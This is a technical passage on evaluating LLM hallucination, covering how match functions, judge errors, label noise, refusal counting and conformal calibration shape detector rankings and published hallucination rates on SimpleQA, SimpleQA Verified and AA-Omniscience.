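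Part of the fall would happen with any second set of labels, because the detectors that start in first and last place can only move toward the middle. Each combination also has only 100 questions. If half of the responses are wrong, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.1, although comparisons between detectors on the same responses are more precise. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain why good match functions mostly preserved the ranking and bad ones did not.

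Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal when choosing between rules for turning a model's stated confidence into a probability that its answer is right. They compared rules by the Brier score, the average squared difference between this probability and a label of 1 for right or 0 for wrong. A lower score is better.

In their pilot, the model's raw confidence gave one correct answer a probability of 1.00, and a recalibrated rule gave it 0.72. With the human label of 1, the squared errors are 0 and 0.08, so raw confidence scores better. Exact match wrongly labelled the answer 0, which changes the errors to 1.00 and 0.52 and puts the recalibrated rule ahead. Every false mismatch shifts the comparison toward whichever rule is less confident in the answer.

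Over 141 answers, the rules chosen with exact-match labels scored 0.239 better than raw confidence by exact match but 0.103 worse by human labels. If the system gave only answers with a probability of at least 0.8, the chosen rules would withhold 57 more right answers per 100 answers than raw confidence would, and only 8 more wrong ones. On a second set of questions, the chosen rules were 0.017 worse by human labels, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero.

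### Choosing the match function after the fact

A researcher can make a detector look better than it is by choosing the match function. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested this with 14 detectors on several question-answering datasets. For each detector, they looked for the match function and threshold that gave it the best results and counted how often the detector ranked in the top three.

A detector that uses only the least probable token in a response was in the top three in 12.5% of tests when the researchers averaged over several LLM judges, and in 50% with the most favourable match function. A detector that uses only the length of the answer rose from 31% to 56%, and 13 of the 14 detectors improved. A researcher who tries several thresholds and reports the best one could produce the same effect by accident, though the experiment doesn't show that anyone has deliberately chosen a match function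 to favour a detector.

### What kind of label noise matters

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) added different kinds of errors to human labels and re-scored the same detectors. Its benchmark, TRIVIA+, contains responses that three models wrote using supplied documents. A response counts as a hallucination if the document contradicts it or doesn't support it.

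The paper uses four noisy versions of the labels. The first flipped labels at random. The second used the verdicts of individual annotators who had disagreed with the final label, the third substituted dissenting votes chosen at random from all annotators, and the fourth came from a language model. The paper gives the noise level as 15% for all four, but also reports that the language model's labels were only 74.9% accurate, so about 25% of them were wrong.

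The table shows each detector's F1, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of hallucinations that it catches.

| Detector | Human labels | Language model's labels | Dissenting annotators | Dissenting votes | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.694 | – | 0.680 | 0.651 | 0.609 |
| LLM judge with examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.682 | 0.636 | 0.613 |
| LLM judge with optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.664 | 0.622 | 0.607 |
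| SelfCheckGPT | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.678 | 0.644 | 0.611 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.664 | 0.612 | 0.620 |

The kind of noise determined whether the detectors looked better or worse. Random flips lowered every score, while the language model's labels raised every score the paper reports for them, even though they contained the most errors. Labels from dissenting annotators left the scores almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues say that both kinds of human disagreement gave results similar to the clean labels, but the randomly substituted votes lowered F1 by 0.03 to 0.06.

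The language model's labels also changed the comparison between detectors. With human labels, SelfCheckGPT, which checks a response against other samples from a model, scored slightly higher than the judge with the optimised prompt. With the language model's labels, it scored 0.15 lower. These labels appear to be the verdicts of the plain LLM judge, since both have an accuracy of 74.9% and the judge has no result in the column for these labels. The next two detectors in the table use modified versions of that judge's prompt, so they probably repeat many of its mistakes, which these labels count as correct.

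### Can an LLM judge share the detector's mistakes?

The TRIVIA+ result bears on the main objection to replacing ROUGE with an LLM judge, which is that the judge and the detector can make the same errors. Many detectors also rely on language models. Some prompt the model to assess whether its own answer is true, and others prompt it to state its confidence. If the judge and the detector both treat the same popular misconception as true, the detector gives a wrong response a low suspicion score and the judge labels it correct, which makes the measured AUROC too high.

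Santilli and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen, especially if the same model serves as the judge and as part of the detector. They also suggest that a judge's verdict and a model's stated confidence might both depend on the style or vocabulary of an answer. They argue that the effect is limited because LLM judges make relatively few mistakes, but they still recommend checking a judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

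Whether a few labelling mistakes matter depends on how close the detectors' scores are. If 5% of the accepted responses and 5% of the rejected ones have the wrong label, about 10% of the pairs that AUROC compares contain at least one mislabelled response. That is enough to reverse an AUROC difference of a few hundredths. The reply is also weaker for models that are rarely wrong, such as the one above with a 5% error rate. Mistakes aren't always rare, either, since the judge in TRIVIA+ was wrong on a quarter of the responses.

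Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using several judges with different models and prompts, calculating an AUROC from each judge's labels, and averaging the results. They found that with a single judge, the choice of judge could cause the AUROC to vary with a standard deviation of up to 0.04, and that using four judges roughly halved this variation. Averaging does not remove misconceptions that all the judges share. Ilia and Aziz instead recommend testing the judge by ranking the detectors with human labels on a sample and checking whether the judge's labels produce the same ranking.

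## Observation of benchmarks: what published hallucination rates count

Most benchmarks that publish hallucination rates use an LLM judge as the match function. Many of these judges can return a separate verdict when the model declines to answer. The published rate therefore depends on how the benchmark counts declined questions and on the judge's mistakes.

### Four rates from one set of results

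Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 25 wrongly and declines the other 15. Its hallucination rate could be 25%, 29.4%, 40% or 62.5%, depending on the definition.

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of all its questions that a model answers wrongly, which is 25% here. The paper also reports the share of attempted questions that the model answers correctly, which leaves 25 wrong answers in 85 attempts, or 29.4%. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations too, which gives 40% of all questions.

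The highest rate comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of specialist knowledge by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, divide the wrong answers by all responses that are not fully correct:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

In the example, this is 25 / 40, or 62.5%. It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

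| Rate | Calculation | Result | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per question | 25 / 100 | 25% | Wei and colleagues |
| Wrong answers per attempted question | 25 / 85 | 29.4% | Wei and colleagues, as the complement |
| Wrong answers and refusals per question | 40 / 100 | 40% | *The Illusion of Progress* |
| Wrong answers per question not answered correctly | 25 / 40 | 62.5% | Jackson and colleagues |

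The choice of rate can reverse a comparison between real models. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on a cleaned set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge. The next table applies the four formulas to three of its results from September 2025.

| Model | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those attempted | Wrong or declined | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
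|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 43.6% | 44.1% | 44.7% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 43.7% | 46.2% | 49.1% | 89.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 64.5% | 16.3% | 45.9% | 80.8% | 20.2% |

Claude Opus 4 has by far the lowest rate in two columns and by far the highest in another. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5.

The AA-Omniscience rate can rise when a model learns more facts. If the model in the first example learned the answers to the 15 questions it declined, it would have 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. Its rate per attempted question would fall from 29.4% to 25%, but its AA-Omniscience rate would rise from 62.5% to 100%, because every response that wasn't right would be wrong. The rate is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy, which Artificial Analysis publishes alongside it.

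Scores on version 1.1 of the benchmark, which launched in October 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, show how far accuracy and hallucination rate can diverge. On the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, is therefore about 69% (22 / 32). Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it is not among the top three for net score. Its net score is therefore at most 46, which means it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

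The denominator of a hallucination rate is easy to mistake. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the AA-Omniscience rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. But it gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of the same questions. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly. The model therefore answered about 40% of all questions wrongly (88% of 46%), which fits its reported net score of 13.

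### How the judges grade answers

SimpleQA uses a prompted ChatGPT model to compare each response with the reference answer and assign one of three grades. A response is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and doesn't contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if the contradiction is hedged. Otherwise, it counts as not attempted.

Haas and colleagues kept these grades but changed the judge's instructions. They first had the original judge grade each response ten times, with a setting that makes its output more random, and read the responses whose grades varied most. Many contained extra information, gave an approximate number, claimed that the information didn't exist, or declined indirectly. The new instructions tell the judge to grade only the part of a response that answers the question, and to accept any number within a range stored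 with the reference.

Small differences in wording can decide whether a response counts as wrong or declined. In the SimpleQA Verified prompt, "Malia" is an incorrect answer to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, because it leaves out Sasha. A response that names Malia and adds that the model isn't sure about the other child is "not attempted". If the reference answer is 120,000 citations, "100k" is incorrect but "around 100k" is "not attempted". A model could therefore lower its rate of wrong answers by giving vaguer numbers.

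The benchmarks also differ in how they grade lists of guesses. SimpleQA marks a response as incorrect if it names the right footballer and adds that another may have scored too. SimpleQA Verified counts a list of alternatives as "not attempted" unless the response settles on one. The AA-Omniscience prompt also assigns "not attempted" to a response that says the model doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but suggests two philosophers, one of whom is right.

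AA-Omniscience adds a fourth grade for answers that are accurate but have the wrong level of detail. If the reference is 24.8, for example, "25" is partly correct. Some examples in the 2025 grading prompt are hard to reconcile:

- "28.1 million" is only partly correct against a reference of 28 million because it is too detailed, but "100.2 million" is correct against 100 million.
- "1.5" is incorrect against version number "1.5.0", although the prompt itself describes the answer as "correct but incomplete".
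- A height of "1.75" is correct against 1.73 m, although the prompt requires numbers to be right to the last significant figure.

These inconsistencies matter because grading an answer as partly correct lowers the hallucination rate. If the judge regraded 5 of the 60 right answers in the first example as partly correct, the rate would fall from 62.5% to 55.6% (25 / 45). A judge that is stricter about detail can therefore make a model appear to hallucinate less.

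False mismatches have the opposite effect, and they can raise the AA-Omniscience rate by many more percentage points than the rate per question. Suppose a model answers 90 questions correctly and 5 wrongly and declines 5, and the judge rejects 3 of the right answers. The rate per question rises from 5% to 8%, while the AA-Omniscience rate rises from 50% to 61.5%.

Some judges have no grade for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* reproduces the judge prompt for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. The judge can only grade an answer's correctness "yes" or "no", and a response without a final answer gets "no", the same as a wrong one. Subtracting such a benchmark's accuracy from 100% gives the combined rate of wrong answers and refusals, which was 40% in the first example.

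### How scoring can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this kind of scoring helps explain why models keep hallucinating. In Jackson and colleagues' summary of the argument, most benchmarks reward guessing over declining to answer, so training models to do well on them reinforces overconfidence. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

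SimpleQA separates refusals from errors, but its headline score still rewards some guessing. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, which simplifies to

F = 2 × right / (questions + attempted)

The model in the first example has an F-score of 120 / 185, or 64.9%. If it guessed on the 15 questions it had declined and got 6 right, its F-score would rise to 66%, although its wrong answers would increase from 25 to 34. One more guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, or about 32% here. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this loophole and credit Kalai with pointing it out, but Haas and colleagues kept the F-score as their main measure.

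Wei and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty p for each wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above p / (1 + p). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, which AA-Omniscience uses for its net score, and 90% for a penalty of 9. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, so any single value is somewhat arbitrary.

Penalties for wrong answers can favor a model that declines every question. Such a model would have a net score of 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original AA-Omniscience results. Jackson and colleagues reply that no model did this, and that even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest reducing the penalty to 0.5 in a future version. This would raise the scores of models that answer, but a model that always declined would still score 0 and rank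 above any model with a negative score.

Whether a model declines to answer also depends on its instructions. In AA-Omniscience, models are instructed that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer. A model may guess more often without this instruction, so refusal rates from tests with different prompts aren't directly comparable.

### Refusals in tests of hallucination detectors

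Papers on hallucination detection also disagree about how to label refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* treats them as hallucinations, even in its human raters' labels. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a detector meant to work on unseen models, labels explicit refusals as truthful, along with correct answers.

How refusals are counted can determine whether a detector appears to work. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.75 for telling the 25 wrong answers in the first example from the 60 right ones, and it gives all 15 refusals the lowest suspicion scores. If refusals count as truthful, its AUROC rises to 0.80, because it correctly ranks every wrong answer above every refusal. If refusals count as hallucinations, its AUROC falls to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. If the detector gave refusals the highest scores instead, its AUROC would be 0.60 under the first rule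 and 0.84 under the second. In all four cases, its AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones is still 0.75.

### The effect of cleaning the references

Haas and colleagues published an F-score for Gemini 2.5 Pro after each step of cleaning SimpleQA. They first removed near-duplicates, questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content, and questions from overrepresented topics. The table starts after these removals.

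| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Before checking the references | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Correct or remove doubtful non-numeric references | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| Remove numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Add acceptable ranges to numeric references | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove questions that the leading models all answered correctly | 1,000 | 55.6% |

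The range step is the clearest test of the grading rule because the questions stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted almost every question, so the increase of 1.9 points means about 20 answers changed from wrong to right. For the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, the reference was 8,282 and a model answered 8,333, which was wrong under the old rule and is right under the new one.

Some of these changes may not be corrections. Another question asked for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference was 2,111,578, and a model gave 2,111,532 as the exact number. The new rule accepts any answer between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157. Someone who wants a rough figure would accept the model's answer, but on a strict reading of the question, the wider range turns a true error into a false match.

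The last step made the test harder, which removed most of the increase in the score. The final score of 55.6% is close to the 55.1% on the original SimpleQA, so comparing only these two scores would suggest that cleaning had almost no effect. The score had risen by 4.4 points as the test shrank from 1,218 to 1,073 questions, though part of this rise came from removing questions.

For other models, the selection of questions makes the effect of cleaning even harder to see. When choosing between similar questions, Haas and colleagues favoured those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on SimpleQA. The selection probably explains much of this drop, because it used GPT-4o and a predecessor of the two Claude models.

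Artificial Analysis also corrected faulty questions for AA-Omniscience v1.1. It removed questions that were too easy for models, dropped 600 that it had already published, and added new ones, reducing the total from 6,000 to 3,000. It shows each model's net score on both versions, and most models score lower on the new one. It attributes the lower scores to the change in questions, not to the models. Since it made all these changes together, the scores don't show the effect of the corrections alone.

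Google's FACTS Parametric benchmark, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), includes only questions whose answers don't change or that specify a date, and Wikipedia must explicitly support every answer. These rules guard against outdated references but exclude facts that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

### The effect of replacing the judge

AA-Omniscience has used three judge models in less than a year. Artificial Analysis replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash Preview after the older model was deprecated, then switched to GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026.

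In its August announcement, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports the effect only on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Most models' scores changed by less than 1 point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points. The company attributes the slight rise in scores to more robust grading. But the same update changed the judge for two other benchmarks and the tasks and grader for a fourth, so the figures don't isolate the effect on AA-Omniscience.

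A small change in the index could also accompany a large change in the hallucination rate, which made up only 4% of the index at the time. A 10-point change in a model's rate would have moved the index by just 0.4 points. A rise in accuracy wouldn't show that the new judge was better either, since more false matches would also raise accuracy.

### Checks against people

None of these benchmarks publishes both the false match rate a and the false mismatch rate b of its judge. SimpleQA comes closest. After finishing the dataset, Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 of its questions, and the judge marked 56 of the answers as incorrect. The researchers then examined all 56:

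| Reason the answer was marked incorrect | Answers |
|---|---|
| The judge rejected a right answer | 15 |
| The question or its reference was faulty | 28 |
| The person answered incompletely or misread a source | 13 |

The person was responsible for only 13 of the 56 errors. If the other 944 answers all matched their references, the judge rejected 15 of 959 matching answers, so b was about 1.6%. The researchers didn't report checking the accepted answers, so the sample gives no estimate of a. The value of b may be higher for models, whose answers are often longer than a person's.

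Together, the judge and the faulty questions added 4.3 points to this person's error rate. An error floor like this matters most for nearly perfect models. Haas and colleagues report that models with tools such as web search already score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, whose cleaner references should lower the floor.

Wei and colleagues also read 300 model responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the judge on two. They don't say in which direction. If both were right answers marked incorrect, about 2% of the judge's "incorrect" verdicts were mistaken, and GPT-4o's measured error rate of 60.8% would be about 1.2 points too high. If both were wrong answers marked correct, the rate would be about 0.8 points too low.

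The reports on the other benchmarks give less detail. Haas and colleagues read the responses that most confused the old judge, but they give no agreement figure for the new one. Jackson and colleagues say they chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human grading better than three other models did, but they don't say how often it agreed. Artificial Analysis reports "strong agreement with human judgment" for GPT-5.6 Luna but gives no number. On its methodology page, it mentions human validation of this judge on Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. The judge prompts for both tests allow only two verdicts, so success on them wouldn't show how well the judge separates wrong, partly right and declined answers on AA-Omniscience.

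## Calibrating the match threshold to bound the true error rate

Researchers with an imperfect match function can still put an upper limit on the true error rate if people check a small sample of responses. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed using the sample to set the match threshold β high enough that few wrong responses pass, then adding a margin to the measured error rate to cover those that do.

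### Why the bound holds

Suppose people check n responses. Let C be the number that are really wrong, L₂ the number that the match function marks as wrong, L₁ the number of false matches and M the number of false mismatches. The match function marks as wrong the C − L₁ wrong responses that it catches and the M right responses that it rejects, so

L₂ = C − L₁ + M

L₁ + L₂ = C + M

Since M can't be negative, C ≤ L₁ + L₂. Dividing both sides by n shows that the true error rate is at most the measured rate plus the share of responses that are false matches.

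This share is a fraction of all responses, whereas the false match rate a is a fraction of only the wrong ones. If 5% of responses are wrong and the match function accepts 10% of those, a is 10%, but false matches make up only 0.5% of all responses. The share is also easier to estimate precisely than a, because every checked response contributes to the estimate.

In an earlier example, 20 of 100 responses were wrong, and the match function accepted 3 of them and rejected 4 of the 80 correct ones. Suppose this match function was an LLM judge that scores similarity from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 7. The table adds invented results for other thresholds.

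| β | False matches (L₁) | False mismatches (M) | Total mistakes | Marked wrong (L₂) | L₁ + L₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 14 | 21 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 17 | 22 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 24 |
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 28 | 29 |
| 9 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

Raising the threshold β can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse, so L₁ never rises and M never falls. The total number of mistakes can rise or fall, and here it falls from 20 to 7 and then rises back to 20.

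### Choosing the threshold

Conformal risk control is a way of setting a threshold on one set of data so that the expected loss on new data stays below a chosen level α. It needs a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises, which rules out the total number of mistakes but not L₁. The rule is to take the smallest β for which

(L₁(β) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 100 checked responses and an α of 5%, the rule allows at most four false matches. In the table, a threshold of 6 produces five, which gives 6/101, or 5.9%. A threshold of 7 produces three, which gives 4/101, or 4.0%, so the threshold under this rule is 7.

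The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen response as a false match. Suppose we also knew the human verdict on that response and chose the smallest β at which at most a fraction α of all n + 1 responses are false matches. If the responses are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new response is no more likely to be a false match than any other, so its chance of being one is at most α. The actual rule counts the new response as a false match whatever its verdict, so its β is at least as high. Raising β cannot increase the chance of a false match, so that chance is still at most α.

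The researcher then grades a large test with this threshold, which requires no further work by hand, and reports

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + α + ε

where ε allows for chance in which test questions were sampled. If the judge in the example marks 21% of 10,000 new responses as wrong, the true rate is at most 26%, plus about 0.7 points for ε at 95% confidence.

The margin can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of checked responses, even if the match function makes no mistakes in the sample. With 100 checked responses, the minimum margin is about one percentage point, which is negligible for a model with a true error rate of 20% but about doubles the reported rate of a model with a true error rate of 1%. A margin of 0.1 points requires at least 999 checked responses with no false match among them.

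### An error in the printed rule

The rule that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues printed in their paper of May 2024 is different. It takes the smallest β for which

n/(n + 1) × Σ(1 − m) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where the sum runs over the checked responses. The sum should be an average, as it is in the paper's general version of the rule, but there is a larger problem. The term 1 − m is 1 whenever the match function marks a response as wrong, so the sum is L₂, which rises with β. The smallest threshold that satisfies the printed rule is therefore always the bottom of the scale, provided that α is at least 1/(n + 1).

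In the example, the printed rule would set β to 0. The match function would then accept every response, so the measured error rate would be 0% and the upper bound would be 5%, although 20% of the responses are wrong.

This looks like a misprint, because the preceding argument is about L₁. That argument supports a term that is 1 if the raters call the response wrong and the match function accepts it, and 0 otherwise. Unlike 1 − m, this term requires a human verdict on every response in the sample.

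### The checks on 100 responses

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested their match functions on two datasets, TriviaQA and Temporal Sequences. They drew 100 questions at random from each and compared Gemini Pro's responses with the reference answers by hand. The last column of the table is the number of mistakes plus 1, divided by 101.

| Dataset | Similarity score | Threshold | Mistakes in 100 | Margin |
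|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Recall | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 points |
| TriviaQA | F1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.0 points |
| Temporal Sequences | F1 | 0.25 | 45 | 45.5 points |
| Temporal Sequences | Recall | 0.5 | 13 | 13.9 points |
| Temporal Sequences | LLM judge, 0–10 | 7 | 4 | 5.0 points |

The chosen match function was recall for TriviaQA and an LLM judge for Temporal Sequences. An LLM judge made two mistakes on TriviaQA, so recall did slightly better on short answers.

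The paper doesn't separate false matches from false mismatches. The margins may therefore be wider than necessary, but they are safe because false matches can't outnumber total mistakes. Most of F1's 45 mistakes were probably false mismatches, since a long, correct explanation such as the one about Jennifer and the library has an F1 close to zero. In that case F1 would need only a small margin, but its measured error rate would be far too high. Recall, which is more lenient with long responses, probably produced more false matches.

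The comparison also favours the judge somewhat, because the researchers chose its threshold on the Temporal Sequences sample but kept the TriviaQA thresholds for F1 and recall. They also compared all three scores on the same 100 responses, while the guarantee covers only the search for one threshold on one score, with α fixed in advance. Someone who tries several scores and keeps the best will sometimes pick one that did well on that sample by chance. Checking the chosen score on a second sample would solve this.

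### Adding abstention

The loss also depends on a second threshold, λ, the confidence score below which the model declines a question. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues set λ with the same conformal rule. They generate one response to each question at temperature 0, which makes the model pick its most likely words, and ten more with random variation. The confidence score is the number of the ten that agree with the first response. Raising λ can remove wrong answers but cannot add them, so the measured risk never increases as λ rises, as the rule requires.

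Setting λ doesn't require hand-checking, because the match function supplies the labels. The researchers could therefore use up to 3,200 questions to set λ, compared with 100 for β.

The two guarantees add up. Suppose that λ holds the measured risk at α₁ and β holds the share of false matches at α₂. Every wrong answer that the model gives is either one that the match function catches or a false match. The expected share of questions with an answer that the match function rejects is at most α₁. The share with a false match is at most α₂, because declining questions can remove false matches but can't create them. So

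true risk ≤ α₁ + α₂

On Temporal Sequences, a target of 10% for the measured risk and a margin of 5% for false matches (α₂) give a limit of 15% on the true error rate. Leaving out α₂ can be a serious mistake. In the SQL study by Liu and colleagues, the abstention rule met its limit when judged by the automatic grader's labels, but not when judged by the experts' labels.

The next table gives results for the largest calibration sets, 3,200 questions for Temporal Sequences and 800 for TriviaQA. "Match count" compares the responses one pair at a time. "Expected match count" uses a single prompt to ask the model how many of the ten responses agree, then averages the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The third score is the log-probability of the first response.

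| Dataset and target (α₁) | Confidence score | Measured risk on test questions | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Expected match count | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Match count | 6.5% | 11.2% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Log-probability | 8.4% | 21.9% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected match count | 3.5% | 33.1% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Match count | 1.5% | 40.5% |
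| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Log-probability | 3.8% | 61.4% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 7.1% | 65.3% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 0% | 100% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Log-probability | 6.2% | 54.4% |

All of the measured risks are below their targets. On Temporal Sequences with a target of 10%, the model declined about half as many questions using the expected match count as it did using the log-probability. On TriviaQA, it declined fewer using the log-probability than using the expected match count. Using the match count, it declined every TriviaQA question, presumably because the measured risk was above 10% even when all ten extra responses had to agree, and the only stricter setting for a whole-number score is to decline everything.

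The paper attributes the difference between the datasets to log-probability becoming less informative as responses get longer. Another possibility is that the grading favoured the match counts. On Temporal Sequences, Gemini Pro wrote the responses, counted the matches and graded the responses against the references, and the plain match count used the same prompt as the grading. If the model makes the same mistakes when counting matches as when grading, the match counts will predict its grades better than they predict the truth. TriviaQA responses were graded by recall instead, and there the match counts lost their advantage. The experiments can't separate the two explanations. The limit of α₁ + α₂ holds either way, because α₂ comes from the human checks.

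A researcher with 100 hand-checked responses could also set λ directly on the human verdicts, which is simpler and bounds the true risk without any margin for false matches. To guarantee a true risk of 10% on Temporal Sequences, the two-step method must allow 5 points for α₂ and aim for a measured risk of 5%, which meant declining 33.1% of questions. With 100 calibration questions and a target of 10%, using the expected match count as the confidence score meant declining 14.9% of questions on average. Those 100 questions were labeled by the match function, so the figure is only a rough guide to what human labels would give. A λ set on 100 questions would also vary more from sample to sample than one set on a larger calibration set. A researcher who wants to compare several confidence scores, or measure the risk on thousands of test questions, still needs a match function.

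### The cost of false mismatches

False mismatches can't break the upper bound, but they make the model decline more questions than it needs to. Let ẽ be the measured error rate when the model answers everything. Each declined question removes at most one response that the match function marks as wrong, so to bring the measured risk down to α₁, the model has to decline at least a share

ẽ − α₁

of the questions. In the earlier example, a model with a true error rate of 5% had a measured rate of 9.25%. A user who will tolerate a risk of 5% could let this model answer every question. Going by the measured rate, the model has to decline at least 4.25% of them.

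In practice the model has to decline more questions than it would with a perfect confidence score, because no score picks out exactly the responses that the match function rejects. On Temporal Sequences, the measured risk was 12.3% when the model declined almost nothing. With a perfect confidence score, the model could have lowered the risk to 8.2% by declining about 4% of questions, but with the expected match count it declined 11.7%. The match function would have marked only about a third of those withheld responses as wrong. With the log-probability as the score, the share was under a fifth.

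False mismatches are especially hard to withhold because they are right answers, and the model may be confident in them. Suppose a confidence score identifies every wrong response but doesn't distinguish the right responses that the match function rejects from those it accepts. A share b of the answers the model gives will then count as wrong, so it can answer at most a share α₁/b of the questions. With a false mismatch rate b of 5% and a target α₁ of 2%, the model can answer only 40% of the questions, even though all of its answers are right.

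Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derived a similar minimum for a stricter target, the share of wrong responses among the questions answered. If p is the share answered, the wrong responses are at most αp among those and 1 − p among the rest. The error rate without abstention, μ, is therefore at most αp + (1 − p), and the model has to decline at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

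The table applies both formulas with a target of 10%. Its first two rows use Kotte's average error rates for five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The other rows use the pilot study by Feng and colleagues, in which 141 answers were graded both by people and by exact match.

| Test | Error rate without abstention | Minimum declined (10% of all questions) | Minimum declined (10% of questions answered) |
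|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, exact match | 44.1% | 34.1% | 37.9% |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 80.4% | 70.4% | 78.2% |
| Feng and colleagues, exact match | 52.5% | 42.5% | 47.2% |
| Feng and colleagues, human labels | 18.4% | 8.4% | 9.3% |

Kotte rightly recommends calculating the minimum before calibrating anything, since no confidence score or statistical bound can get below it. But the calculation is only as reliable as the match function. In the pilot, replacing exact match with human labels cut the minimum by about four fifths. The experiments found no usable threshold for any model on Natural Questions, even with a target of 20%, but they used exact match, which rejects many right answers, so some of that difficulty probably comes from the grading.

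### Limits of the guarantee

The bound is only an upper limit, and the true error rate can be far below it. Exact match produces almost no false matches, so it needs almost no margin, but in Feng and colleagues' pilot its upper bound would have been above 52% for a true rate of 18.4%. Upper bounds also can't rank models. If one model's true rate is at most 12% and another's is at most 15%, either model could be better.

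The same argument in reverse gives a lower bound. The number of false mismatches, M, can only rise with β, so a researcher can take the largest β for which (M + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α. The true error rate is then at least the rate measured at that threshold minus α. In the example with 100 responses, this threshold is also 7, so with an α of 5% the true rate lies between 16% and 26%, ignoring sampling error in the measured rate. The two bounds can use different thresholds, but the researcher then has to grade the test twice.

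The guarantee also holds only on average over all the samples the researcher might have drawn, so for a particular sample the share of false matches can be higher than α. With 4 false matches in 100 responses, the margin is 5 points, but 95% confidence that it is large enough requires a margin of 8.9 points.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that a calibration method with a high-confidence guarantee would give a high-confidence version of the bound. They tested such methods for abstention, but some of the results don't fit the formulas. With 10 calibration questions and a target risk of 10%, one method declined to answer only 0.4% of questions on Temporal Sequences and had a measured risk of 12.3%. By the paper's formula, even a model with no errors on 10 questions could have a risk of up to 34%, so the method should have declined to answer every question.

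### Using the false mismatches to tighten the bound

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, kept the term that the simpler bound drops. Their match function is an entailment classifier, which accepts a response if it is unlikely to contradict the reference answer, and they set its threshold on human labels to limit false matches. Among the questions that the model answers,

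true error rate = measured error rate + share of false matches − share of false mismatches

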